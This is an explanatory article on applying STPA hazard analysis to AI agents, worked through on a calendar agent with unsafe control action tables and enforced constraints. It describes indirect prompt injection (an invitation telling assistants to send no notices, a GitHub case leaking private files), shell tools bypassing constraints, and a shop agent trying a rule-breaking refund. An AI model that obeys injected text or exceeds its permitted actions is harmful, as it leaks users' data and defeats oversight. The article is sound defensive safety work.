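# System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for AI agents: unsafe control actions and security constraints

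## What STPA is, and why a tool call counts as a control action

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, the branch of safety engineering that identifies how a system could cause harm before it does. An analyst using STPA describes the system as a set of controllers, such as pilots, computers or plant managers, that issue commands, and works out when each command would be dangerous. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed the method, and engineers use it widely in aviation and in work on autonomous vehicles.

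Researchers have recently begun to apply STPA to AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the next step and carries it out by calling software tools, for example to move a meeting, send an email or overwrite a record. Each call is a command to something outside the model, so STPA's questions about commands apply to it. STPA fits agents well, though they differ in a few ways from the brake computers and flight crews in the classic examples.

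### Accidents in which nothing breaks

STPA is based on Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which attributes accidents to inadequate control over how a system behaves. A broken part can cause an accident, but so can interactions between parts that all work as designed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for practitioners, collects cases of the second kind.

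One example is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as very sensitive sensors on the legs detected landing. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded during the descent. This was expected behaviour, but nobody had written it into the software's requirements, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that stage. The programmers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. The software shut down the engines while the craft was still 40 metres above the surface. Another example involves the car ferries of Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off, so the device disabled the cars when a ferry carried them. The ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived to clear the decks.

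Older methods of hazard analysis focus on failures. To build a fault tree, the analyst starts from an unwanted event and traces it back through combinations of failures linked by AND and OR. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists how each part could fail and follows the consequences. With either method, the analyst can then assign probabilities to the failures and combine them, which makes sense if failures are random and the parts behave the same way together as they do alone. Leveson and Thomas accept that these assumptions were close enough to true for electromechanical systems, but object that software and people do not fail at random. Leveson argues in her opening chapter of *An STPA Primer* (2013) that a program can be perfectly reliable and meet every one of its requirements, yet still be unsafe because the requirements were wrong.

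Leveson and Thomas also report that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the scenarios that the older methods found and many more, at lower cost. This claim deserves some caution because they are proponents of the method and their handbook deliberately leaves out references. The argument from cases like the Mars lander doesn't depend on it.

### The four steps

STPA has four steps. The handbook's example of an airliner's automatic wheel brakes is enough to define the terms.

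The analyst begins with losses and hazards. A **loss** is any outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable. Here it is death or injury, but a leak of sensitive information or a failed mission would also qualify. A **hazard** is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions in the environment. For the brakes, one hazard is that the aircraft slows down too little after landing. This may harm nobody on a long, empty runway, but people may die if the runway is short and there is an obstacle beyond it. Separating hazards from losses is useful because the aircraft's designers have some control over its deceleration but none over what stands at the end of the runway. A hazard also shouldn't name a component. "Brake failure" is one possible cause of the hazard, and an analyst who starts there will tend to overlook the others. Inverting the hazard gives the constraint that the aircraft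 must decelerate at no less than a certain rate within a set number of seconds after touching down.

Next the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands whom. A **controller** is a person, program or device that issues commands, called **control actions**, to a controlled process and receives feedback about that process. In the airliner, the flight crew arms a brake control unit. The unit sends the Brake command to the wheel brakes and gets feedback from wheel-speed sensors and switches that detect weight on the wheels. The unit is therefore both a controller and a controlled process. A controller chooses commands using its **process model**, which is what it believes about the state of the process, such as that the aircraft has landed or is skidding. Leveson and Thomas warn that an arrow in the diagram means only that a channel for the command exists, not that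 the command will arrive or have any effect.

Drawing the diagram can already expose flaws, such as a controller that lacks the feedback it needs to choose safely. The systematic search comes in the third step, where the analyst looks for the contexts in which each control action is unsafe. An **unsafe control action (UCA)** is a control action that leads to a hazard in a particular context, whether because the controller gives it, withholds it, mistimes it or keeps it up for the wrong length of time. For example, the Brake command is essential while an aircraft rolls along the runway after landing but dangerous during a normal takeoff. No engineer would build in a command that was always unsafe, so a list of commands alone would be of little use. The analyst instead records each command with the circumstances that make it unsafe and a reference to the hazard it leads to. Each UCA then yields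 a constraint on the controller, in this case that the brake unit must not brake during a normal takeoff.

The fourth step is to find **loss scenarios**, which explain how a UCA could occur or how a correct action could fail to take effect. Suppose the unit is armed but does not brake after landing. One possible scenario is that its process model still shows the aircraft in the air because no touchdown signal has arrived. The analyst must then explain why the signal is missing. The wheels may be hydroplaning on a wet runway and turning too slowly, a crosswind may have produced conflicting readings, a filter may be delaying the wheel-speed signal, or a sensor may have failed. Of these causes, a traditional failure analysis would normally include only the failed sensor. In other scenarios, the unit sends the Brake command, but a wiring error keeps it from reaching the actuator.

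An accident in Moscow in 2012 followed much this pattern, with thrust reversers in place of wheel brakes. A Tupolev airliner touched down softly in a crosswind. The weight-on-wheels switches did not activate, so the reversers would not deploy. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The engines drove the aircraft forward, and it hit a highway embankment. Both the automation and the crew had a false process model of the landing, and the crew's action would have been right if their model had been accurate.

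### Adding an attacker

*Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) applies STPA to computer security under the name STPA-Sec. Security analysis commonly treats threats as the immediate cause of losses. STPA-Sec focuses instead on how the system's structure allowed it to enter a vulnerable state that a threat could exploit. The method is meant for a team of security, operations and domain experts who start from the losses and work downward.

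The change to the procedure is small. Leveson and Thomas keep the control structure and the search for UCAs the same as for safety. In the fourth step, the analyst also asks at each point of the loop whether an adversary could have planted the flaw in the controller's decision-making, or injected, spoofed, tampered with, intercepted or read the feedback or the command. For the airliner, the possible reasons for a missing touchdown signal now include somebody spoofing or blocking the wheel-speed reading, or cutting the power to the sensors. The hazard (an aircraft that does not slow down) and the constraint (the unit must brake) stay the same.

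This is an advantage for AI agents. A language model may send a confidential file to the wrong person because it misread a request, or because an outsider planted instructions to do so. The same constraint on sending the file applies in both cases, but it may need stronger enforcement against an attacker, who can keep trying until one attempt succeeds. Leveson (2020) later proposed a single definition that covers both safety and security, and treats neither as equivalent to reliability.

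### The agent as a controller

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, apply STPA to a small agent that resolves scheduling conflicts in a user's calendar. The agent has three tools: `list_events` returns the events with their details, `update_event` modifies an event, and `send_email` sends an email. The agent works in a loop. The model plans and decides whether to call a tool. If it calls one, the result goes into the model's context (the text it works from), and the model plans again.

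In their illustration, a user books an appointment for the treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at an hour when he already has a work meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent's notification email discloses details of the appointment to colleagues. No attacker is involved, and every tool works, since the meeting is moved and the email arrives. The user agreed to the new time, but not to the wording of the email. The disclosure could be called a mistake by the model, but a search for broken components would find nothing to repair.

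Set beside the airliner, the agent's loop has the same parts.

| Part of the loop | Wheel brakes | Calendar agent |
|---|---|---|
| Higher controller | Flight crew | User |
| Controller | Brake control unit | Agent (the model and the program that runs it) |
| Control action | Brake command | Call to `update_event` or `send_email` |
| Controlled process | Wheel brakes | Calendar, other people's inboxes |
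| Feedback | Wheel speed, weight on wheels | Tool results |
| Process model | "The aircraft has landed" | The model's context, roughly |

Leveson and Thomas distinguish control from influence. Control involves decisions made to achieve a goal and usually some authority over the thing controlled. A high temperature reading may prompt a controller to switch on a fan, but the reading is only feedback. A call to `update_event` is a control action by this definition because the model selects it to resolve a conflict and it changes the calendar. For the third step, the call's most important similarity to the Brake command is that moving a meeting is harmless in one context and damaging in another, and the call itself doesn't show which context applies.

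The analogy in the last row of the table is the loosest. In *STPA intro*, Thomas (2018) says a process model contains the current state of the system, the ways the process can change state, and the required relationships among its variables. An agent's context can hold some of each, in the events it lists, the tool descriptions and the user's instructions. But engineers can write down the brake unit's process model as a short list of variables, whereas an agent's context is open-ended text, and the language model also draws on what it learned in training, which nobody can list. STPA can still be applied to agents, because it has always covered human controllers such as the flight crew, whose beliefs are no easier to list. The fourth step is harder, though, because it is difficult to explain why a controller chose wrongly when it has no written decision rule to inspect.

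Another difference is that the brake unit receives the crew's orders and the wheel speeds as separate inputs. In an agent, as Doshi and colleagues point out, tool results often go into the same context as everything else, where they can influence all later reasoning. This matters for security because a sentence in a calendar invitation can work as an instruction, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. In control-loop terms, something that should only have been feedback has acted as a command from someone with no authority to give one.

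### Reading and changing

A read-only tool such as `list_events` returns information without changing anything outside the model. A **state-changing tool** alters something outside the model, for example by editing a record, sending a message or changing a permission. The search for UCAs focuses mainly on state-changing tools, since those are the calls that can put a calendar or an inbox into a hazardous state.

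The analysis should also cover read-only tools, because what an agent reads shapes what it does next. Doshi and colleagues cite a case on GitHub, a service for hosting code, in which injected instructions led an agent to read sensitive files from a private repository and then publish their contents. The read changed nothing, but the agent could not have published the contents without it. A missing read can also cause harm. An agent that moves a meeting without checking the calendar again may act on a schedule that has since changed, much like a brake unit that never got its touchdown signal. The analyst catches such cases in STPA's fourth step by looking for feedback that is missing, late or false. Leveson and Thomas do not worry much about an analyst who mislabels a control action as feedback, because the same scenarios turn up one step later.

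Some tools are hard to classify. A web search changes no record, but it sends the query to someone else's server, so a search that includes a patient's name in effect sends that name to a third party. The cautious choice is to count such a tool as state-changing.

An agent can obtain its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for declaring tools to an agent and calling them, which Anthropic introduced in 2024. According to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026), the latest version is dated 28 July 2026. A tool's provider can attach annotations to it, which the MCP project's blog says describe such things as whether the tool is read-only, is destructive or reaches outside its local environment. These annotations are optional, and the protocol's advice is to treat tools as untrusted, so Doshi and colleagues conclude that the software on the agent's side cannot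 reliably get the labels it would need, and somebody has to check what each tool really changes.

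## Finding the unsafe control actions of a state-changing tool

The calendar agent is small enough to analyse tool by tool. It runs after every edit to the user's calendar, and two of its three tools, `update_event` and `send_email`, are state-changing.

Doshi and colleagues use a shortened form of STPA. They list the agent's stakeholders, derive possible losses from what each stakeholder values, identify the behaviour that could cause each loss, and write requirements for the losses that matter most. The first of their two requirements is that notification emails contain only essential details of the event, and no private information unless the user has explicitly authorised it. The second is that the agent promptly notify all other attendees whenever it changes an event.

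They do not examine each control action in turn for ways it could be unsafe. The analysis below does that for their agent, following Leveson and Thomas's rules. Its losses, hazards, tables and scenarios are new, and nobody has tried them on a running agent. The two published requirements serve as a check on the result.

### Losses, hazards and control structure

Two losses are enough to show the method:

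- **L-1:** Somebody learns private information that they have no right to know.
- **L-2:** People miss a meeting, or turn up for one that is not taking place.

Doshi and colleagues count late notice of a change as a loss to attendees. In STPA's terms it fits better as a hazard, because the harm comes from missing the meeting, and late notice does no harm to an attendee who was going to be away that day anyway.

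The hazards are as follows, with the loss that each leads to in brackets:

- **H-1:** The system has delivered details of an event to somebody who may not see them. [L-1]
- **H-2:** Somebody is relying on a schedule that is impossible or out of date. [L-2]

Either state can pass without harm, for instance if Bob deletes the email unread, but the designers never want the system in either one. Leveson and Thomas advise against using words such as "unsafe" or "accidental" in a hazard because they don't specify what is wrong with the state. They add that if an unsafe control action leads to none of the listed hazards, the list is probably missing one. For example, if the agent erases a meeting's agenda while moving the meeting, the harm fits neither H-1 nor H-2, so an analysis for real use would need a third hazard for lost event details.

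In the control structure, the user instructs the agent and approves or rejects the moves it proposes, and the agent commands the calendar and the mail service. This structure has two weak spots. First, other people can edit the same calendar, so an event may move without any command from the agent. Second, Doshi and colleagues imagine an agent that may negotiate over email, but none of its three tools reads email, so if Bob replies that he can't make three o'clock, the agent can't see his answer.

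### The parts of an unsafe control action

Leveson and Thomas write every UCA in five parts:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Controller | The agent |
| Type | gives |
| Control action | `send_email` |
| Context | when the body contains details that the recipient may not see |
| Link to hazard | [H-1] |

Analysts tend to make mistakes when writing the context of an unsafe control action. Some write a result instead. "The agent sends an email that embarrasses the user" gives no circumstances, so nobody can derive a rule from it. Others write a belief, as in "the agent moves a meeting when it wrongly thinks the new slot is free". The context should give the true state, that the slot is taken, because the false belief is one possible cause and causes belong to the fourth step.

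This rules out the entry "calls `update_event` on a stale list", because the danger is moving an event into a taken slot, and a stale list is one possible cause. A stale list does no harm if nothing has changed since the agent read it. Even a fresh list may not be enough, because somebody can take the slot in the second between the read and the write.

### Eight slots

Two state-changing tools and four types make eight slots. A slot can hold several UCAs or none.

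| Type | `update_event` | `send_email` |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | **UCA-1:** The agent does not call `update_event` when two events clash and the user has approved a new time for one of them. [H-2] | **UCA-5:** The agent does not call `send_email` to an attendee when the event has changed since that attendee's last notice. [H-2] |
| Given | **UCA-2:** The agent calls `update_event` to move an event when the user has not approved the move. [H-2]<br>**UCA-3:** The agent calls `update_event` when the new text contains details that the event's attendees may not see. [H-1] | **UCA-6:** The agent calls `send_email` when the body contains details that the recipient may not see. [H-1] |
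| Too early, too late or out of order | **UCA-4:** The agent calls `update_event` to move an event after another event has taken the new slot. [H-2] | **UCA-7:** The agent calls `send_email` to announce a move before `update_event` has made it. [H-2] |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Not applicable to a single call | Not applicable to a single call |

UCA-6 is the leak in the clinic appointment story. UCA-3 leaks the same information through the event description. An agent explaining a change could write "moved because of a clinic appointment" in the description of the meeting with Bob, where Bob can read it without receiving any email. The published requirement on private information covers only notification emails, so it would not prevent this. UCA-3 was found because the "given" slot for `update_event` had to be checked against both hazards.

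Leveson and Thomas keep entries like UCA-2 even when a safeguard is in place, because the safeguard can fail and designers would want to prevent the unsafe command even if it doesn't. Here the safeguard is the user's approval of every move, which could fail if the agent takes "yes, sure" as the answer to a different question from the one the user had in mind.

The four types also suit other software built around a language model. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to analyze hazards. The hazards it identifies include failing to log a model call, which is a withheld action, and emailing a report while validation errors are unresolved, which is an action given in the wrong context.

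Much of the harm a tool call can do depends on its arguments. For commands with parameters, Leveson and Thomas tell the analyst to consider values that are too small, too large or in the wrong direction. For example, an aircraft's brake unit can brake too weakly, or brake one side harder and turn the aircraft. These categories come from physical quantities, but in an email they roughly correspond to saying too little (omitting the new time), saying too much (mentioning the appointment) and writing to the wrong Bob. `update_event` needs the same analysis because it combines several commands. It can change an event's time, description or list of attendees, and adding an attendee could show that person everything in the event.

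They say the four types are provably complete, so no control action can be unsafe in a fifth way. This claim covers only the types, and an analyst can still miss a context in which an action is unsafe in one of those four ways.

### When duration matters

A single call to `send_email` has no duration, so it cannot stop too soon. Leveson and Thomas reserve the duration type for commands that continue over time, such as steady pressure on a brake. They mark it "not applicable" for the flight crew's command to power off the brake unit. The unit can stay off too long, but the analyst finds that danger under the command to power it on, as a command not given or given too late.

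*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) has a table of the same four types for a software engineer supervising a coding model. The table leaves the duration column blank for the engineer's chat commands and for the command to kill the model's instance. It lists timing errors for the kill command, such as killing the instance only after the model has refused several commands.

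Duration matters for a batch job. Suppose the agent had a tool that emailed the new time of a conference to 200 attendees over several minutes. If the job stopped after 80 emails, the other 120 people would still be relying on the old time. If the organiser reversed the change halfway through and the job kept running, the later recipients would get the wrong time.

Standing permissions are the other common case. A user might let the agent send emails without his approval while he is on a flight. If the permission outlasts the flight, the agent keeps sending emails that nobody has checked. Here the user is the controller, and the permission is his control action.

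Software often splits an action of this kind into two calls, one to grant access and one to revoke it. Each call is instantaneous, so the analysis treats access that lasts too long as a revocation that came late or never. Leveson and Thomas treat separate Start Brake and Stop Brake commands this way and find that the analysis covers the same problems. But if a tool can grant access and no tool can revoke it, the analyst can miss access that doesn't end, because they mark the grant's duration "not applicable" and find no revoke command on the list. Before marking duration "not applicable", an analyst should find the command that ends whatever the call began.

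### A context table for `send_email`

To fill the eight slots, the analyst has to think of the right contexts. John Thomas devised the context table to find them more systematically, and he explains it in a chapter of *An STPA Primer*. The analyst takes one control action, lists the conditions that affect whether it is safe, and writes a row for every combination of their values. For each row, the analyst judges whether giving the command is safe and whether withholding it is safe.

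His example is the command to open a train's doors. Withholding it can be dangerous or harmless, depending on whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency, whether the train is at a platform and whether somebody is stuck in the doorway. These four conditions have two values each, which makes 16 combinations, but many merge. If the train is moving, keeping the doors shut leads to none of the hazards whatever the other conditions are, so eight combinations become one row. After all the merges, six rows remain.

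For `send_email`, three yes/no questions give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rows:

| Row | Does the recipient attend the event? | Does the body contain details the recipient may not see? | Has the event changed since the recipient's last notice? | Unsafe if given? | Unsafe if withheld? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes (H-2) |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (H-1) | Yes (H-2) |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
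| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes (H-1) | No |
| 5 | No | No | Yes | No | No, unless the change removed the recipient |
| 6 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes (H-1) | No, unless the change removed the recipient |
| 7 | No | No | No | No | No |
| 8 | No | Yes | No | Yes (H-1) | No |

An email in row 3 repeats what the attendee already knows, which is a nuisance but not one of the losses. The primer reaches the same conclusion about doors that stay shut at a platform when nobody is in danger.

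Apart from the exception in rows 5 and 6, the table reduces to two rules. Sending is unsafe whenever the body contains details that the recipient is not allowed to see. Not sending is unsafe whenever an attendee has not heard about a change. Doshi and colleagues reached two similar requirements by their shorter method, which is some reassurance about both analyses.

Row 2 shows a conflict that isn't visible from the two requirements alone. The agent has drafted an email containing private details to an attendee who needs to know about a change. Sending it leaks the details, but holding it back leaves the attendee with the old time. A similar conflict arises when a fire breaks out on the train while it is moving. Thomas uses such rows as a prompt to look beyond the controller in question, for example by letting passengers move to the next carriage and applying the brakes. The calendar agent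 needs a different draft, because a security constraint that merely blocked the leaking email would replace H-1 with H-2.

Rows 5 and 6 show a flaw in the questions. If the user removes Carol from a meeting, she is no longer attending, so on a plain reading nobody has to tell her, and she turns up to the meeting. *An STPA Primer* requires the values of each condition to cover every possibility, and gives the example of a door that can be partly open as well as open or closed. The question about attendance needs a third answer for people who were attending when they were last notified. The published requirement to notify "all other event attendees" has the same gap if it means the people on the list after the change.

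The table above also has no question about commands the agent has received. *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2016) sorts the conditions that matter to a software controller into three groups: the controller's internal variables, variables that store data or commands from other components, and variables of the environment. In the table, the body of the email is internal to the agent, and the attendees and changes belong to the calendar. The user's permission to disclose a private detail is an important command that the published requirement mentions but the table omits. Adding a question about it would double the table to 16 rows.

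Every further yes/no question doubles the table, so ten questions would make 1,024 rows. Thomas keeps tables manageable by choosing broad conditions, such as one column covering all emergencies that require evacuation. For large tables, the analyst can state rules and let software fill in the rows. The software also reports rows where two rules conflict or no rule applies. Thomas's chapter describes tables with hundreds of rows built from a few rules.

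The primer reports that applying the method to its own earlier tables of UCAs always revealed missing entries. It says the method finds every UCA for the conditions considered, but an analyst may still leave out a condition or misjudge a row, and it describes leaving one out as the less likely mistake. With `send_email`, leaving out a condition was the more likely mistake, because the sixteen judgements were easy and choosing the conditions was hard. This may well be typical of tools that take free text, because nobody has a ready-made list of what matters about an email.

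The questions also show what the agent needs to know. It can get the attendees from `list_events`, and it could use a log of sent notices to answer the question about changes. None of the three tools returns a label for what Bob may see. Doshi and colleagues warn that a language model may fail to infer from an appointment's title that the appointment is sensitive.

### Why an attendee might not hear about a change

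In the fourth step, the analyst looks for the causes of each UCA, such as UCA-5, in which the agent does not email an attendee about a change. *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) sorts the causal scenarios into four classes by which part of the control loop went wrong: the controller, the feedback, the path that carries the command, or the controlled process. For each class, the analyst specifies the input and output of that part, then asks how that input could lead to that output.

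The agent's process model can be wrong even when the feedback is correct. For example, the calendar shows the new time and lists Bob as an attendee, but the agent still doesn't email him. The agent may mistake an earlier draft in its context for a sent email, or assume that the calendar service notifies attendees automatically.

**Injected instructions.** The agent again receives correct feedback about the change, but another input makes sending no notice look reasonable. An outsider has sent an invitation and written in its description that the organiser will inform everyone and that assistants should send no notices. `list_events` returns this text along with the event, and the agent complies. Thomas's scheme groups this scenario with the wrong process model, since in both cases the controller had the right information and chose badly.

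**Missing feedback.** Bob attends, but `list_events` cuts off long lists of attendees, so the agent never receives his name. The tool may still be working as specified. Thomas makes this point with the Mars Polar Lander. If its touchdown sensors worked as specified, they must have been responding to vibration above a threshold.

**A call can fail silently.** The agent calls `send_email`, and the mail service replies that it has accepted the message. Bob's address is out of date, so the email bounces, and the bounce notice goes to the user's inbox, which the agent can't read. Strictly speaking, UCA-5 has not occurred, because the agent gave the right command, but H-2 still follows. If the email arrived but Bob's spam filter hid it, the problem would lie in the controlled process.

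Leveson and Thomas warn against stopping at a list of separate factors such as "bounced email" or "no access to the inbox", because accidents often require several together. They also note that controllers commonly assume their earlier commands worked, especially when no feedback would show otherwise. In a fuller scenario that combines these factors, the email bounces, the agent never sees the notice and tells the user that everyone knows, so the user doesn't phone Bob.

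For UCAs of the "given" type, the problem on the command path is reversed, and the process receives a command that the controller did not send. This could plausibly happen with UCA-6 if the agent writes a clean two-line notice but the mail software appends the whole earlier conversation, including a message about the clinic. A check of the agent's draft alone would miss the appended conversation.

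Thomas says that practitioners have tested the four classes for eight years, on projects in fields including aviation, nuclear power and software, and found scenarios that earlier work had overlooked in every case. This is the developer's own summary, from tutorial slides. He also lists drawbacks: the approach has more rules, takes longer to learn, and may or may not take longer to carry out.

A language model has no written decision rule, so analysts could search indefinitely for possible reasons it might make a bad choice. Engineers can repair problems such as bounced emails and shortened lists once somebody has thought of them, but the sensible response to bad choices by the model is a constraint that holds whatever the model decides.

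### Tools whose actions nobody can list

STPA's third step starts from a list of control actions, which is hard to write for a shell tool. A shell tool runs a line of text as a command on a computer, so this one tool can delete a folder, install a program or send a file to a stranger's server. Tools that execute code can do the same things. The control action "the agent runs a command" can therefore be unsafe in endless ways, depending on the command.

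A shell can also let the agent bypass constraints on other tools. If the shell has network access and the right credentials, the agent can contact the mail service directly without using `send_email`. UCA-6 still correctly describes a danger, but a constraint on `send_email` no longer covers every email the agent can send.

Doshi and colleagues limit their work to agents built for one task because they consider it difficult to state precise safety requirements for a general-purpose agent, given its wide scope. They argue that narrow agents are more feasible to secure and still useful to companies for jobs such as rescheduling meetings. They did not compare narrow and general agents in an experiment.

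The argument is convincing about the analysis, because an analyst can finish a table for two state-changing tools and reviewers can check it. But a narrow agent can still be unsafe. The calendar agent had only three tools and leaked a medical appointment. Narrow agents also can't take on work that their designers didn't foresee, which is what many people want agents for. Doshi and colleagues observe that many developers let coding agents act with little oversight and accept risks such as deleted files and malicious code.

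The two kinds of tool are also not sharply separated. An email body is free text, so nobody can list every possible email. Analyzing `send_email` was still manageable because H-1 depends on a single property of the text, whether it contains details that the recipient is not allowed to see. A shell command has too many potentially harmful properties for a short set of questions to cover.

An analyst can still make progress with a general agent. Losses and hazards don't depend on the list of tools, so the first step of STPA works as before. For the third step, the analyst can group commands by their effect, such as deleting files outside the project, sending data off the machine or changing who has access. Leveson and Thomas similarly begin with broad actions, such as a climb manoeuvre, and later break them down into the pilot's individual commands. The groups will not be complete, but each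 can have its own row in a UCA table.

When nobody can judge the command itself, the context can describe the agent's surroundings instead. An example is "The agent runs a shell command when the session can read private files and can reach the internet. [H-1]" This treats every command as if it might be the worst one possible, which is crude but doesn't require predicting what the model will type. Engineers can make the leak much harder by removing the session's access to either the files or the internet. They can go further and put the shell in a sandbox, a closed environment in which other software handles every file write and network connection. The analyst can then list those operations as the control actions.

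Another option is to analyse the people who supervise the agent. An engineer watching a coding model has only a few commands, so *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* could tabulate when killing the instance would be too early or too late without knowing what the model might type. The weakness is that a shell command can finish before anyone reacts. Doshi and colleagues accept that the right choice for safety-critical or other high-stakes settings may be an agent with very little autonomy, or no agent.

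## Turning each unsafe control action into an enforced security constraint

Each UCA in the calendar agent's table describes something the agent must not do, so the analyst can write the matching constraint by changing little more than the verb. Following Leveson and Thomas, the analyst inverts UCA-6, the email that leaks private details, to get "The agent must not call `send_email` when the body contains details that the recipient may not see. [UCA-6]" The reference in brackets lets a reviewer trace the constraint back to the UCA, and from there to the hazard and the loss. Making the constraint hold is much harder when a language model chooses the calls.

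### Inverting the unsafe control actions

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) gives a sentence pattern for the constraint that matches each type of UCA. If withholding a command is unsafe in some context, the controller shall provide it in that context. If providing it is unsafe, the controller shall not provide it. For bad timing, the controller shall provide the command within a set number of seconds of some event, and for bad duration, it shall stop providing the command within a set number of seconds.

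These patterns help to expose missing numbers. UCA-5 is the missing notice of a change. If we simply invert it, the constraint is that the agent must send the email, and an agent that sends it next week complies. Doshi and colleagues' requirement to notify attendees "promptly" is also too vague for a program to check. To fill in the timing pattern, somebody has to choose a deadline, which may depend on the meeting. An email sent an hour after the change does no harm if the meeting is next Thursday, but it is useless if the meeting starts ten minutes after the change.

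Inverting a UCA also carries any mistake in it into the constraint. UCA-5 leaves out Carol, so its constraint does too, until the analyst rewrites the UCA to cover "anyone who attended before or after the change".

Leveson and Thomas advise against specifying a particular solution in a system-level constraint, because choosing one early can lead designers to overlook a better one. This advice also suits UCA-6, whose constraint leaves the designer free to filter emails, ask the user, or remove the agent's ability to write free text.

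All of these constraints aim to prevent a hazard. Leveson and Thomas also write constraints for the case where the hazard has already arisen. For example, if two aircraft come closer than the minimum separation, the system must detect it and keep them from colliding. The calendar agent needs two constraints of this form:

- **SC-1:** If the system has delivered details of an event to somebody who may not see them, it must detect this and keep the details from spreading further. [H-1]
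- **SC-2:** If somebody is relying on a schedule that is impossible or out of date, the system must detect this and correct them before the meeting. [H-2]

SC-2 can prevent the loss entirely, since a phone call before the meeting gives Bob the right time. It also covers the bounced email, which no constraint on the agent's calls would have prevented. SC-1 can do much less, because the disclosure can't be undone once Bob has read an email about a clinic. So it makes sense to block doubtful disclosures, but to handle missed notices with retries and alerts.

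### From two requirements to two specifications

A language model may interpret a requirement differently from run to run, and nobody can verify that it will comply. Doshi and colleagues therefore rewrite each of their two requirements as a specification that a program can check.

The requirement to keep unauthorised private information out of notification emails becomes SPEC1, a rule about information flow. Under SPEC1, all details of an event are private from people who do not attend it, and anything derived from private information is at least as private. The user can explicitly confirm how private something is. Every `send_email` call must leave out data that must be kept from the recipient.

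The requirement to notify attendees promptly becomes SPEC2, a rule about the order of calls. Directly after each `update_event`, the agent must send one email to every attendee of the event.

After the rewriting, a program can look up whether Bob is on the attendee list, instead of having to judge whether a detail counts as a "personal reason". The user is the only attendee of the clinic appointment, so SPEC1 makes it private to everyone else without a model having to recognise that it is medical. But SPEC1 restricts only `send_email`, so it does no more than the original requirement to prevent UCA-3.

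SPEC2 also has a gap. It applies to every call to `update_event`, including calls that fail, so read literally, it would require the agent to announce a move that never happened. *APPA* (2026) presents a system that controls agents' tool calls and logs a call's effect only after the call succeeds. SPEC2 needs the same condition, requiring an announcement only after `update_event` succeeds.

### Four tiers of enforcement

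Doshi and colleagues sort the rules for an agent into four tiers. The rules can concern data flow or the order of calls.

- **Blocklist:** The program refuses the action. For example, private data may not flow into `send_email`.
- **Mustlist:** The program requires the action. For example, one email to each attendee must follow every `update_event`.
- **Allowlist:** The action goes ahead without a question to the user. For example, the agent needs no permission for the first notice to each attendee after a change.
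- **Confirmation:** The user decides. For example, the agent must ask before it includes private information in an email.

The first two tiers correspond closely to types of UCA, although Doshi and colleagues don't make the connection. A blocklist deals with actions that are unsafe when given, and a mustlist with actions that are unsafe when withheld. Allowlists and confirmations mostly determine how often the agent interrupts the user.

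A mustlist is harder to enforce than a blocklist. A program that intercepts tool calls can refuse a bad one, but when the agent doesn't send Bob a required email, there is no call to intercept. The program could refuse all other calls until the email has gone out, but this fails if the model stops making calls. It is safer for the program to keep its own list of required notices and send any that the model doesn't. Doshi and colleagues do not specify how a mustlist should work.

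They suggest several ways to loosen or tighten the tiers. A cautious developer could block `send_email` whenever the agent has called `list_events`, while a less cautious one could allow emails that follow an approved template. They also suggest asking for confirmation before emails to outsiders but not before internal ones. This would not have protected the user in their example, because the agent disclosed his clinic appointment to colleagues.

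### Why the check sits outside the model

Doshi and colleagues want something independent of the agent to intercept and evaluate each tool call before it runs. A rule in the agent's instructions is only one more piece of text influencing the model's output.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from a simulated shop. The agent's instructions said that refunds must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. A customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to PayPal, and the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tried to issue it. The refund did not go through when a program checked the requested payment method against the order record before allowing the call. Newer models may break such rules less often, but a lower rate does not guarantee compliance. It is safer to assume, as *APPA* does, that the model may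 propose any tool call, whether because of injected instructions, a hallucination or poor reasoning.

The check can run in a gateway between the agent and its tools. Microsoft's draft specification *MCP Security Gateway* (2025) defines one that intercepts calls made through the Model Context Protocol. A gateway controls only the calls that pass through it, so the agent must have no other route to the mail service. Doshi and colleagues have so far analysed a formal model of their design and still plan to build the program that would intercept real calls.

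### The labels a check needs

A program can't apply SPEC1 without knowing which data is private and which tools send data to other people. Doshi and colleagues want MCP servers, the programs that provide tools to an agent, to supply at least three labels:

- **Capabilities:** whether a tool can read, write, execute code or do some combination of these.
- **Confidentiality:** whether the data is sensitive.
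- **Trust level:** whether the tool's output is verified or untrusted.

Each label is a key with a value, and the value can be "unsure". A program could then block data marked "private" from entering a tool marked as writing to the outside, and ask the user when it is unclear whether the data identifies a person.

MCP currently offers much less than this. A post by Model Context Protocol (2026), the project that maintains the standard, describes four yes/no hints that a server can attach to a tool:

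| Hint | Question it answers | Value assumed if absent |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Could a change destroy something? | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the call with the same arguments? | No |
| `openWorldHint` | Does the tool deal with outside entities? | Yes |

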